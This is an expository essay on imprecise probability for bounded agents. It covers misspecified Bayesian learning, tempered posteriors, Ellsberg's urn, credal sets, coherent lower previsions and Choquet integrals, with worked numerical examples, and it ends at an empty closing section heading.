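# Imprecise probability, credal sets and semimeasures as beliefs for bounded agents

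## Bounded agents and hypotheses that leave out the truth

Imprecise probability is a family of mathematical models of belief in which an agent need not give every event a single exact probability. In Bayesianism, the orthodox model, one probability distribution represents everything the agent believes, and the agent learns by conditioning it on evidence. A credal set replaces the single distribution with a set of them; a lower prevision records the highest price an agent would pay for an uncertain payoff; a semimeasure assigns probabilities that may sum to less than one. Evidence is often too thin to support an exact number, which is one reason to use such models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of a rise in global temperature of more than four degrees by 2080, where it is hard to say why the probability should be 0.75 rather than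 0.75001.

Another reason is that a bounded agent, meaning one with limited computation, cannot include an exact description of its world among the hypotheses it considers. Its beliefs leave something out however much evidence it collects, and it is important to know how this affects the usual guarantees about learning.

### Learning by Bayes' rule

The environment determines what an agent observes after each of its actions. A policy is a rule that picks the next action based on the history so far. At each step the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it tries to make the total large. The agent does not know its environment. It starts with a hypothesis class, which is the set of descriptions of the environment it can consider, and a prior, which is a probability distribution over that class. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis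 assigned to the observation, then rescales the products to add up to one. The result is the posterior. The agent forecasts with the mixture, which is the average of all its hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their current probabilities.

Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads with probability 3/4 or with probability 1/4, and gives each a prior probability of 1/2. The agent's mixture of the two then gives heads a probability of 1/2. If the coin lands heads, the agent multiplies each prior by the probability of heads under that hypothesis. The products are 3/8 and 1/8, which rescale to 3/4 and 1/4, so the new forecast of heads is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8. Each further head multiplies the odds in favor of the 3/4 hypothesis by three, and each tail divides them by three.

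Regret measures how far such an agent's total reward falls short of a stated benchmark. If the agent earns 60 over 100 rounds and the best fixed action would have earned 75, its regret against that action is 15. Theorists look for regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because the average shortfall per round then shrinks towards zero.

A setting is realizable if some hypothesis in the class describes the true environment completely and exactly, and unrealizable if none does. The essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a prior as having a grain of truth if it gives the true environment a positive probability, and as misspecified if that probability is zero.

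### Why an exact model is out of reach

Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that agents in the physical world face an unrealizable setting. An exact description of the world in terms of states and transitions would need an astronomical number of states. A family of distributions wide enough to include exact physical law would also be intractable, because the physical world performs far more computation than the agent can.

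A Bayesian agent has to evaluate its hypotheses, so each hypothesis must take less computation than the agent as a whole. A world that contains the agent carries out the agent's computation and everything else, so the agent's hypotheses cannot include a complete model of that world. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls this limit irreflexivity and infers that if Omega has a perfect model of Bob, Bob cannot have a perfect model of Omega, because it would include a perfect model of himself. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, said in an interview quoted in the essay that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity."

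An agent's hypotheses can leave out the truth even when its opponent is no more powerful than it is. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players, Alice and Bob, who know the game but not each other's strategy. Each assumes that the other's strategy lies in some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, so a player who adopts it is no longer an opponent the other has considered. The grain of truth problem is to find a natural class that contains strategies that learn to do well against all its members. It remains open, despite progress with reflective oracles, which are idealized devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device.

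One reader of the essay on Bayesianism objected that learning may not require exact simulation. Suppose a function labels graphs with numbers, and there are two hypotheses about the label. It is either the size of the largest clique, a set of vertices all joined to each other, or the size of the largest independent set, a set in which no two vertices are joined. Both quantities are infeasible to compute on large graphs in general. But a learner that can choose its own examples can submit a graph of n vertices with every possible edge. The label will be n under the clique hypothesis and 1 under the independent set hypothesis, so the learner can identify the true hypothesis without simulating it.

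The reply in the same discussion accepts the example but denies that it generalizes. It argues that no one will find a hypothesis class that people can specify in practice, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the real universe. This is a plausibility judgement rather than a theorem, but it looks right. The clique example also helps the learner less than it seems to, because a learner that has identified the function still cannot compute the label of the next large graph, and an agent that has to act needs that forecast.

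### With a grain of truth and without one

If a Bayesian agent's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it puts some positive weight w on the true distribution Q, the agent's forecasts merge with the truth. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that merging occurs whenever the agent's distribution P gives zero probability only to events that also have zero probability under Q. A grain of truth meets this condition because P then gives every event A a probability of at least w × Q(A). As the forecasts merge, the total variation distance between them and the true probabilities shrinks to zero. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, including events that concern the entire future and not just the next observation.

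The proof in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* tracks the ratio of the observed history's probability under Q to its probability under P. On almost every sequence that Q can produce, this ratio converges to a positive number. Further observations then barely change the ratio, so the two distributions give nearly the same forecasts. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is also close to necessary for merging.

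The guarantee covers only what happens under the policy the agent follows, so the agent may stay wrong for ever about what other actions would have brought. The theorem also requires more than a class that contains the truth. A smooth prior over all possible biases of a coin gives each exact bias probability zero, so the theorem does not apply to a coin with a fixed bias of 0.65, even though the class contains that coin. QuantEcon simulates this case with two agents, a sceptic and an optimist, whose first forecasts of heads are 1/9 and 8/9. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point, but the distance between their beliefs about the whole future has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. A different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, ensures that the two agents converge in this case. For continuous families like this one, it is sensible to reserve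 "misspecified" for cases where no member of the family matches the truth, as *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) does.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when the truth is not among the hypotheses, the posterior still narrows, under certain conditions, to a set he called the asymptotic carrier. For independent observations from one fixed distribution, this set consists of the hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy, a connection that *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) also credits to Berk. The relative entropy of a hypothesis Q from a truth P is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from P. It is zero when the two agree and grows as Q gives less probability to what P produces. Each observation changes the log odds between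 two hypotheses by the log of the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, and on average this change equals the difference between their relative entropies. The odds in favor of the closer hypothesis therefore grow exponentially over many observations.

The carrier may contain more than one hypothesis, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges within it. The same happens with the coin above if it is fair. The hypotheses 3/4 and 1/4 are then equally close to the truth, and if their priors are equal, the odds of 3/4 against 1/4 are 3 raised to the power of the number of heads minus the number of tails. That difference is a random walk that goes arbitrarily far in both directions, so the agent becomes almost certain that the coin favours heads, later becomes almost certain that it favours tails, and keeps switching between the two for ever.

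Jewson points out that more data reduces the influence of a poor prior but generally does not remove the effect of a misspecified model. Under misspecification, the posterior still narrows, but its width no longer reflects how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another. When an agent's actions determine which data it sees, the hypothesis closest to the truth also depends on those actions. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that the posterior then concentrates on hypotheses that are nearly the closest given the frequencies of the agent's past actions, and those frequencies need not converge.

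### One rule and three coins

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the range of outcomes with a single learner. The learner assumes that coin tosses are independent, with a fixed but unknown bias, and that all biases are equally likely. Bayes' rule then reduces to Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

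If the coin has a fixed bias, the class contains the true hypothesis and the forecast converges to that bias.

Now suppose the coin strictly alternates, starting with tails. The forecast converges to 1/2, the fixed bias that best fits the sequence. This is tolerable for an agent that only needs the frequency of heads, but useless for one that has to predict the next toss. After 99 tosses, the rule gives heads a probability of 50/101, slightly below one half, although the next toss is certain to be heads. The hypothesis that each toss is the opposite of the last would correctly predict every toss after the first, but the learner's hypotheses do not include it.

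In the third sequence, the outcomes come in blocks that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. The forecasts at the end of each block are as follows.

| Block just ended | Tosses so far | Heads so far | Forecast of heads | Next block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2 tails |
| 2 tails | 3 | 1 | 2/5 | 4 heads |
| 4 heads | 7 | 5 | 2/3 | 8 tails |
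| 8 tails | 15 | 5 | 6/17, about 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 31 | 21 | 2/3 | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 63 | 21 | 22/65, about 0.34 | 64 heads |

The forecast swings between 2/3 and about 1/3 forever, and at every switch it favours the side that is about to stop coming up. It then takes about a third of the new block to return to even odds. In the block of 32 tails, for example, the forecast still favours heads for the first 11 tosses. Since the blocks double in length, each period of error lasts about twice as long as the one before. Berk's theorem in the form given above does not apply, because the tosses have no fixed distribution and so no bias stays closest.

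### Worse than the best hypothesis in the class

Even when a closest hypothesis exists, a misspecified Bayesian may not soon predict about as well as that hypothesis does. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in which the task is to predict a number Y from a number X. Each data point depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, X is uniform between −1 and 1 and Y is random noise around zero; on tails, X and Y are both exactly zero. The learner's hypotheses are polynomial curves of increasing complexity, and their only false assumption is that the noise has the same size everywhere. The best hypothesis in the class is the flat line Y = 0, which belongs to the simplest model, and the prior gives this model substantial weight.

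The posterior moved towards more and more complex curves as data came in, even though the points at zero lie exactly on the right line. Its predictions were far worse in squared error than those of the flat line. In their main experiments, Grünwald and van Ommen used up to 50 or 100 input variables, only four of which mattered. Ordinary Bayes did very well when the noise was constant, but when half the points were exact zeros it did badly and overestimated its own accuracy. It recovered at very large sample sizes, and needed more data to do so with 100 variables than with 50.

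The mixture causes this failure. An average of many complex curves is not itself a member of the class, and it can give the data a higher probability than any single member does. The mixture here beats the best hypothesis on the logarithmic score, which is minus the log of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, but it loses on squared error. So the failure depends on what the forecasts are for, and Grünwald and van Ommen accept that standard Bayes is fine for someone who cares about the logarithmic score. They also admit that their example is "evilly chosen", and for linear models they demonstrate the effect by simulation without proving it. The example still refutes the assumption that a misspecified posterior always converges on the nearest hypothesis in reasonable time.

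Their repair is a tempered posterior. The learner raises the probability that each hypothesis gave to the data to a power η, the learning rate, before multiplying by the prior. With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner learns nothing. For the two-hypothesis coin, η = 1/2 means that a head multiplies the odds by about 1.7 instead of 3. To choose η, their SafeBayes algorithm runs through the data once for each candidate value. At each data point it computes the average logarithmic loss of a *single* hypothesis drawn from the current tempered posterior, and it keeps the value with the lowest total. Because it scores single hypotheses, a value of η does not score better just because the mixture fits better than its members. In the polynomial example with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4. In the main experiments it far outperformed ordinary Bayes when the model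 was wrong and did only slightly worse when the model was right.

Tempering is useful mostly because it makes a learner commit more slowly. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that once the posterior has concentrated, the learning rate has almost no effect on predictions, whether or not the model is correct. This is consistent with Grünwald and van Ommen's result, because their posterior fails to concentrate over the sample sizes that matter. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) reports that tempered and ordinary posteriors settle on the same hypotheses if they settle at all. Finding a good rate can also be hard. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that one recent selection method cannot distinguish between rates in a standard Gaussian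 model with known variance. No rate can supply a missing hypothesis either, so although Laplace's forecast becomes (ηh + 1)/(ηn + 2) with tempering, on the doubling blocks it still swings towards limits of 1/3 and 2/3.

### Guarantees that assume nothing about the environment

Learning theorists usually respond to an unrealizable setting with an agnostic guarantee, which makes no assumption about the environment and bounds the learner's regret against the best member of a given class of strategies. Laplace's rule has such a guarantee. On any sequence of n tosses, its total logarithmic loss exceeds that of the best fixed bias, chosen in hindsight, by at most log(n + 1), which is about 4.2 in natural logarithms after 63 tosses of the doubling blocks. The bound holds even though the rule forecasts that sequence badly, because every fixed bias forecasts it badly too. An agnostic guarantee therefore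 ensures good performance only if some strategy in the class performs well.

A richer class gives a better benchmark but makes learning much harder. Kosoy and Pathak describe obstacles in three settings. In supervised learning, where the learner predicts labels for given examples, some natural problems are easy in the realizable case but computationally intractable in the agnostic one. In bandit problems, where an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, the regret in the agnostic version grows with the square root of the number of policies in the class. This is hopeless for a large class, and there are impossibility results for infinite classes. In reinforcement learning, where actions also change the situation the agent will face next, agnostic learning usually fails because the agent would need too much data, even with unlimited computing power.

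Other ways of relaxing realizability also have drawbacks. Some theorists let the regret include a term proportional to the distance between the real environment and the nearest model. Appel and Kosoy object that this typically requires a model that is approximately right in *every* state, whereas realistic approximations tend to hold in some region and fail outside it. Others let the environment change adversarially between trials, but even the tractable versions need a simple, unambiguous description of the environment within each trial.

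### Knowing part of the probabilities

All these approaches use complete hypotheses, each of which gives a definite probability for every observation, and try to limit the damage when all of them are wrong. The alternative is to allow hypotheses that describe part of the environment and leave the rest open. A well-known problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 illustrates this kind of partial knowledge.

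An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person chooses first between a bet that wins on red and one that wins on blue, and then between a bet that wins on red or yellow and one that wins on blue or yellow. Many people prefer red in the first choice and "blue or yellow" in the second. No single probability distribution fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue, while the second, where yellow wins either way, requires blue to be more probable than red.

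People who choose in Ellsberg's way favour the bets whose odds they know. Red has a probability of exactly 1/3 and "not red" exactly 2/3, while blue may have any probability from 0 to 2/3 and "not blue" any from 1/3 to 1. The same effect can occur with only two colours, when one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A person who prefers the known urn both for a bet on red and for a bet on black would have to think that each colour has a probability below 1/2 in the unknown urn.

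The interpretation of these choices is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments in which the pattern is rarer than people usually suppose. It also reports an alternative explanation by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that people may suspect whoever offers a bet of rigging the odds, which a model with precise probabilities can accommodate. However people bet, the description of the urn fixes the probability of red and makes the probabilities of blue and yellow sum to 2/3, but gives no reason to pick one division over another. A precise prior must still give blue a single probability, either by picking a division or by averaging over the possible mixtures.

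Economists call it Knightian uncertainty when an agent assigns no single probability to an event, and bounded agents often face it. Appel and Kosoy imagine a household robot that learns to clean and cook. Fixed probabilities give a fairly good description of its own movements and the objects it handles. The robot has only a set of probabilities for the people in the house, and their behavior may depend on what it did yesterday in ways it cannot model.

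## Credal sets and lower previsions

A credal set is a non-empty, closed and convex set of probability distributions that represents a belief. For example, an agent that faces Ellsberg's urn can represent its belief by the set of all distributions that fit the urn's description, without picking one division of the 2/3 probability between blue and yellow.

A gamble is a bounded payoff that depends on an uncertain outcome, such as a bet that pays 1 if the marble is blue. Each distribution in a credal set gives the gamble an expected value. The lower expectation is the smallest of these values and the upper expectation is the largest. For the bet on blue, they are 0 and 2/3. The lower and upper probabilities of an event are the lower and upper expectations of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The lower expectations determine the upper ones, because the upper expectation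 of a gamble f is minus the lower expectation of −f. If the set has only one member, the two expectations are equal and the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

### Why the set is closed and convex

A set of distributions is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, explains why requiring convexity makes little difference. Suppose someone tosses a coin twice, and heads and tails are equally likely on each toss, but the second result may depend on the first. One agent knows that the second toss either always copies the first or always reverses it, but not which. Another agent knows nothing about how the tosses are connected. The first agent's belief contains two distributions, and the second's contains those two and all their mixtures. A gamble's expected value under a mixture always lies between its expected values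 under the components, so adding the mixtures does not change the minimum or the maximum. The two agents therefore have the same lower and upper expectations for every gamble, and Walley concludes that convexity has no practical significance as long as the set alone determines behavior. Convexity can matter when the agent combines the set with other sets.

A convex credal set cannot express some beliefs. For example, an agent may be sure that two tosses of a coin are independent but unsure whether the coin's bias is 0.1 or 0.9. A convex set that contains both hypotheses also contains their equal mixture, which gives heads a probability of 0.5 on each toss but gives two heads a probability of 0.41, not the 0.25 that independence would require. The set therefore cannot express the agent's certainty that the tosses are independent.

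A closed set contains its boundary. Without the boundary, the set of probabilities for the belief that rain is more than 0.2 probable would exclude 0.2 itself. A bet that pays 1 if it rains would then have no smallest expected value, only a lower bound of 0.2 that no member of the set reaches. Adding the boundary doesn't change any such bound, but it removes the difference between "more probable than" and "at least as probable as", which can matter when an agent must choose between two nearly tied options.

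### Computing a lower expectation

Suppose tomorrow will be exactly one of rainy, cloudy or sunny. An agent believes that the probability of rain is at least 0.2 and that the probability of rain or cloud is at most 0.6. The agent considers a gamble that pays 10 if it rains, 4 if it is cloudy and 0 if it is sunny.

If r and c are the probabilities of rain and cloud, sun has probability 1 − r − c. The lower expectation is the smallest value of 10r + 4c subject to r ≥ 0.2, c ≥ 0 and r + c ≤ 0.6. Finding it is a linear programme, which means minimizing or maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. The distributions satisfying these constraints form a triangle, and a linear quantity on a triangle takes its smallest and largest values at corners.

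| Rain | Cloud | Sun | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 6 |

The lower expectation is therefore 2 and the upper expectation is 6. The agent gets both without deciding which distribution in the triangle is right.

### Belief as a pair of prices

An agent's prices for gambles can represent the same belief. Bruno de Finetti identified an agent's degree of belief in an event with a single fair price, at which the agent would either buy or sell a bet on the event. C.A.B. Smith in 1961, and later Peter Williams, allowed the buying and selling prices to differ. Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* gives the example of an agent who will pay at most 30 cents for a ticket worth one euro if some event happens, and will sell it for no less than 70 cents. The agent need not trade at prices in between.

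Peter Walley developed this idea into a general theory in a 1991 book. A lower prevision assigns each gamble the highest price the agent is disposed to pay for it. Strictly, the agent is disposed to pay any price below this number, and may or may not pay the number itself. The upper prevision assigns each gamble the lowest price at which the agent is disposed to sell it. Payoffs are in units that the agent values equally however many it already has.

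Some combinations of prices are irrational. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* gives the example of Jack, a game show contestant who will draw a green, red or black ball from an urn. One prize pays him 10,000 euros for green, 5,000 for red and nothing for black. A second prize pays nothing for green, 5,000 for red and 9,000 for black. If Jack pays 5,000 for the first and 5,500 for the second, he spends 10,500 and gets back at most 10,000, so he loses money whatever he draws. A lower prevision avoids sure loss if no combination of purchases at the agent's prices guarantees a loss.

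Coherence is a stronger requirement than avoiding sure loss. A lower prevision is coherent if the agent's other acceptable trades never imply a higher buying price for a gamble than the one it assigns. Suppose Jack will pay up to 5,000 for the first prize and up to 4,000 for the second, and will sell the second only for more than 6,000. These prices avoid sure loss, but they are not coherent. The table below shows that, whichever ball he draws, selling the second prize for 5,000 is at least as good for him as buying the first for 5,000. Since he already accepts that purchase, he should also accept any selling price above 5,000 for the second prize.

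| Change in Jack's wealth | Green | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the first prize for 5,000 | +5,000 | 0 | −5,000 |
| Sells the second prize for 5,000 | +5,000 | 0 | −4,000 |
| Buys one fifth of the second prize for 800 | −800 | +200 | +1,000 |
| Buys the third prize for 2,800 | −800 | +200 | +1,200 |

The last two rows concern a third prize, which Jack has not yet priced. It pays 2,000 for green, 3,000 for red and 4,000 for black. He would pay 4,000 for the second prize, so he would pay 800 for a fifth of it. Buying the third prize for 2,800 is at least as good as that in every case, so he should be willing to pay 2,800. His prices for the first two prizes do not support a higher price. The natural extension of a set of prices gives every gamble the highest price that the existing ones imply in this way. It is the most cautious coherent lower prevision that respects them. If the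 initial prices avoid sure loss but are incoherent, the natural extension corrects them. Here it would lower Jack's selling price for the second prize from 6,000 to 5,000. If the initial prices incur a sure loss, it gives every gamble an infinite price, so nobody can draw useful conclusions from them.

For an agent with a price for every gamble, coherence reduces to three conditions. Write L(f) for the lower prevision of f.

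- L(f) is at least the smallest payoff of f.
- L(kf) = k × L(f) for every positive number k.
- L(f + g) is at least L(f) + L(g).

De Finetti's single prices satisfy the third condition with equality. For lower previsions, an inequality is appropriate because one gamble can hedge the other. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on blue and a bet on yellow each have a lower prevision of 0. Together they win whenever the marble is not red, so their sum has a lower prevision of 2/3.

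### Two descriptions of one belief

The lower envelope theorem connects the prices to the credal sets. A lower prevision is coherent if and only if some set of probability distributions has it as its lower expectation. The largest such set contains every distribution under which each gamble has an expected value of at least its lower prevision. Each coherent lower prevision on all gambles therefore corresponds to exactly one credal set, and the agent's buying price for a gamble equals the lower expectation over that set. (With infinitely many outcomes, the theorem needs a broader notion of distribution, in which probabilities add up over finitely many separate events but perhaps not over infinitely many.)

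One half of the theorem is easy to check. Any expected value is at least the smallest payoff, and it doubles when the payoffs double, so lower expectations satisfy the first two conditions. For the third, L(f + g) is the expected value of f + g under the distribution that minimizes it. Under that distribution, the expected value of f is at least L(f) and that of g is at least L(g), so L(f + g) is at least L(f) + L(g).

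The other half uses geometry. With finitely many outcomes, a gamble is a list of payoffs, which is a point in space. The three conditions ensure that the gambles with a lower prevision of zero or more form a closed convex cone, meaning that the set contains its boundary and all sums and positive multiples of its members. The cone contains every gamble that cannot lose and no gamble that always loses. If the price of a gamble f is slightly too high, at L(f) + ε, then the gamble "f minus that price" lies outside the cone, so a plane through the origin has the cone on one side and this gamble on the other.

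The plane gives each outcome a weight such that the weighted sum of payoffs is at least zero for every gamble in the cone and negative for the gamble outside it. None of the weights can be negative, because the cone contains a bet on each single outcome. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights form a probability distribution. Every gamble g has an expected value of at least L(g) under this distribution, because g − L(g) is in the cone. The expected value of f is below L(f) + ε. As ε shrinks to zero, some of these distributions approach a limit under which the expected value of f is exactly L(f). Every gamble's price is therefore its expected value under some distribution that gives every other gamble an expected value of at least its own price.

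The same geometry explains why the correspondence requires closed and convex sets. If a distribution lies outside such a set, a plane separates it from the set, and this plane corresponds to a gamble that is worth less under that distribution than under any member of the set. So two different credal sets always assign different prices to at least one gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* points out that without these requirements, several sets can produce the same prices.

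In the weather example, both descriptions give the same price, 2. An agent that gives rain a probability of at least 0.2 would pay 2 for ten bets on rain, which together pay 10 if it rains and nothing otherwise. The gamble pays at least as much as these bets in every kind of weather, so the agent should pay 2 for it. Any higher price could lead to an expected loss, because the gamble's expected value at the corner (0.2, 0, 0.8) is only 2. In general, linear programming duality ensures that the highest price one can justify by combining accepted bets equals the minimum expected value over the credal set.

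### What bounds on events leave out

For a single distribution, the probabilities of events determine the expected value of every gamble, but lower probabilities do not determine every gamble's lower expected value. Suppose an agent believes only that rain is at least as likely as cloud. This implies that cloud has a probability of at most 1/2, and hence that "rain or sun" has a probability of at least 1/2, but it puts no other limit on the probability of any event. The distribution (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) for rain, cloud and sun meets both limits even though it makes cloud four times as likely as rain, so the agent's bounds on events do not capture its belief.

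A bound on the expected value of a gamble can preserve the belief that rain is at least as probable as cloud. A gamble that pays 1 if it rains and −1 if it is cloudy has an expected value equal to the probability of rain minus the probability of cloud, so the agent's belief is that this gamble has a lower expectation of 0. With only the bounds on the probabilities of individual events, the lower expectation would be −1/2.

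Information can also be lost when the bounds on event probabilities are quite tight. In an example of Walley's, a football fan judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. These judgements put the probability of a win between 1/3 and 1/2, of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and of a loss between 0 and 1/3. But the ranges also allow distributions that the judgements rule out, such as 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss, which makes a draw more likely than a win. As a result, a gamble that pays 1 for a win, −1 for a draw and 0 for a loss has a lower expectation of 0 under the original judgements but −1/6 under the ranges. Probabilities conditional on new evidence can differ too. Theorists of lower previsions therefore start with gambles and treat events as a special case.

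### Capacities and the Choquet integral

Many models still start from events, which are easier to ask people about. A capacity assigns each event a number between 0 and 1. The impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and no event gets a smaller number than an event it includes. The core of a capacity is the set of probability distributions that give every event at least the capacity's value.

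The core may be empty. Miranda (2025), in *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions*, gives the example of two exclusive outcomes that each have a lower bound of 0.6. No distribution can meet both bounds, and an agent that used them as buying prices would incur a sure loss. In another of his examples, three outcomes have lower bounds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and each pair has a lower bound of 0.6. The core is not empty, but the bound of 0.1 is incoherent. The pair bounds limit each single outcome to at most 0.4, so the first outcome must have a probability of at least 0.2, and the natural extension raises the first outcome's bound to that value.

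A capacity v is 2-monotone if v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B. A belief function satisfies similar inequalities for any number of events. When there are finitely many outcomes, it can be described more simply as a probability distribution, called mass, over *sets* of outcomes. The belief in an event is the total mass on the sets contained in it. The weather beliefs form a belief function with mass 0.2 on rain, 0.4 on sun, and 0.4 on the set of all three outcomes. The last 0.4 represents evidence that does not distinguish between kinds of weather. The belief in "rain or sun" is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and the belief in "rain or cloud" is 0.2. The core of this belief function is the triangle of distributions from the linear programme.

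The Choquet integral is an expected value computed from a capacity. It counts the smallest payoff in full, then multiplies each further increase in the payoff by the capacity of the event that the payoff is at least that high. The weather gamble pays at least 4 in rain or cloud, and 6 more in rain. The integral is

0 + 4 × v(rain or cloud) + 6 × v(rain) = 4 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.2 = 2,

which matches the lower expectation.

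The Choquet integral equals the minimum expected payoff over the core for every gamble if and only if the capacity is 2-monotone. The integral is the expected payoff under a distribution built by ranking the outcomes from highest payoff to lowest and giving each one the amount by which the capacity grows when it joins those before it. Rain gets 0.2, cloud gets nothing because "rain or cloud" still has only 0.2, and sun gets the remaining 0.8. No distribution in the core gives a lower expected payoff, because each one gives "rain" and "rain or cloud" at least the capacity's values. If the capacity is 2-monotone, the distribution built this way always belongs to the core, so the minimum over the core equals the integral.

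Otherwise, the Choquet integral can be too low, as the two coin tosses show. The lower probability of at least one head is 1/2, which occurs when the second toss copies the first. The lower probability of two heads is 0, which occurs when the second toss reverses the first. The Choquet integral for the number of heads adds these lower probabilities and gives 1/2. But each toss is fair, so every distribution in the core gives an expected number of 1. The integral is too low because no single distribution gives both events their lower probabilities.

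Walley reports that most of the coherent lower probabilities he has met in applications are not 2-monotone, whereas Miranda says in a lecture that almost all models in the literature are, and counts this in the condition's favor. They may be describing different kinds of models. Researchers often favor models that are easy to compute with, such as upper and lower bounds on the probability of each single outcome. These are 2-monotone whenever they are coherent, but sets built from comparisons between events often are not. With three outcomes, every coherent lower probability is 2-monotone, but Walley shows that the football example stops being 2-monotone if we separate scoring draws from goalless ones and add one more comparison.

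### What the members of the set represent

Under the sensitivity analysis reading, one distribution is correct, and the credal set contains the candidates the agent cannot rule out. The agent checks whether its conclusion holds for all of them. This reading fits a physical quantity such as the proportion of blue marbles in an urn.

In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1985) objects to a version of this reading that concerns the agent's own mind, which he calls the "black box" view. On this view, a rational agent has, or is committed to having, one exact probability for each event but cannot measure it precisely. Levi thinks the belief itself may be indeterminate. In that case, every distribution in the set is permissible for calculating expected values, and none is the hidden correct one.

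The difference matters for Ellsberg's bets. If a person has a single hidden distribution, she should use her best estimate of it for both choices, and no single estimate justifies choosing the known odds both times. If many distributions are permissible, expected value does not settle either choice, and she may decide each one on other grounds, such as security. Levi adds that unlimited intelligence would not remove the indeterminacy, because a perfectly clear thinker could still judge that the evidence does not justify an exact probability.

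Walley's reading requires no distribution. The prices describe what the agent is disposed to do, and the credal set is a mathematically convenient summary of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walley thought that most such models capture only some of an agent's dispositions to bet.

A bounded agent's beliefs may be imprecise for more than one reason. Miranda's survey distinguishes indeterminacy, where the agent has no preference between two bets because information is missing or conflicting, from incompleteness, where the agent cannot work out its own probabilities exactly. He counts limited computing power among the causes of incompleteness. More computation could help an agent calculate the consequences of its beliefs, but it would not supply missing information, such as how many of Ellsberg's marbles are blue.

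### True sets and false ones

A single distribution is true only if all its probabilities are correct, whereas a credal set is true if it contains the correct distribution, even if the agent never learns which member that is. Suppose the probabilities of rain, cloud and sun are really 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The weather agent's set contains this distribution, so the gamble's true expected payoff, 3.8, must lie between 2 and 6.

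The probabilities can change from day to day. If each day's distribution, given everything that has happened so far, lies in the set, then an agent that takes the gamble every day will almost surely earn a long-run average of at least 2. This holds even if the distribution changes in response to what the agent did the day before. A household robot that cannot model the people around it can rely on this kind of guarantee, as long as its set is wide enough to cover their behavior.

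If the set doesn't contain the true distribution, the guarantee may fail. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.1 for rain, 0 for cloud and 0.9 for sun. The gamble is then worth 1 on average, so an agent that pays 2 for it every day loses an average of 1 per day. If the total variation distance between the true distribution and the nearest member of the set is d, the true expected payoff falls below the lower expectation by at most d times the difference between the gamble's largest and smallest payoffs. Here the true distribution is at a distance of 0.1 from (0.2, 0, 0.8) and the payoffs range over 10, so the shortfall of 1 is the largest the bound allows.

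A false set can also support some true conclusions. The agent was wrong about rain but right that sun has a probability of at least 0.4, so it can still safely pay 0.4 for a bet on sun.

A coherent agent can still have a false credal set, because coherence only concerns how the agent's prices relate to one another. Such an agent can keep losing money until it checks its beliefs against what happens. Miranda calls coherence the internal part of rationality and agreement with the evidence the external part.

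One precaution is to widen the set. A contamination model does this by starting from a best guess and adding every distribution that mixes the guess with a small share δ of any other distribution. The lower expectation is then (1 − δ) times the expected value under the guess, plus δ times the smallest payoff. If the agent's guess for the weather is (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) and δ is 0.1, the lower expectation of the gamble is 0.9 × 3.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.42 and the upper is 4.42. A larger δ makes the set more likely to contain the true distribution but less informative. At δ = 1 the set contains every distribution, including the true one, and the agent can conclude only that the gamble will pay between 0 and 10.

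### Whether ignorance calls for the widest set

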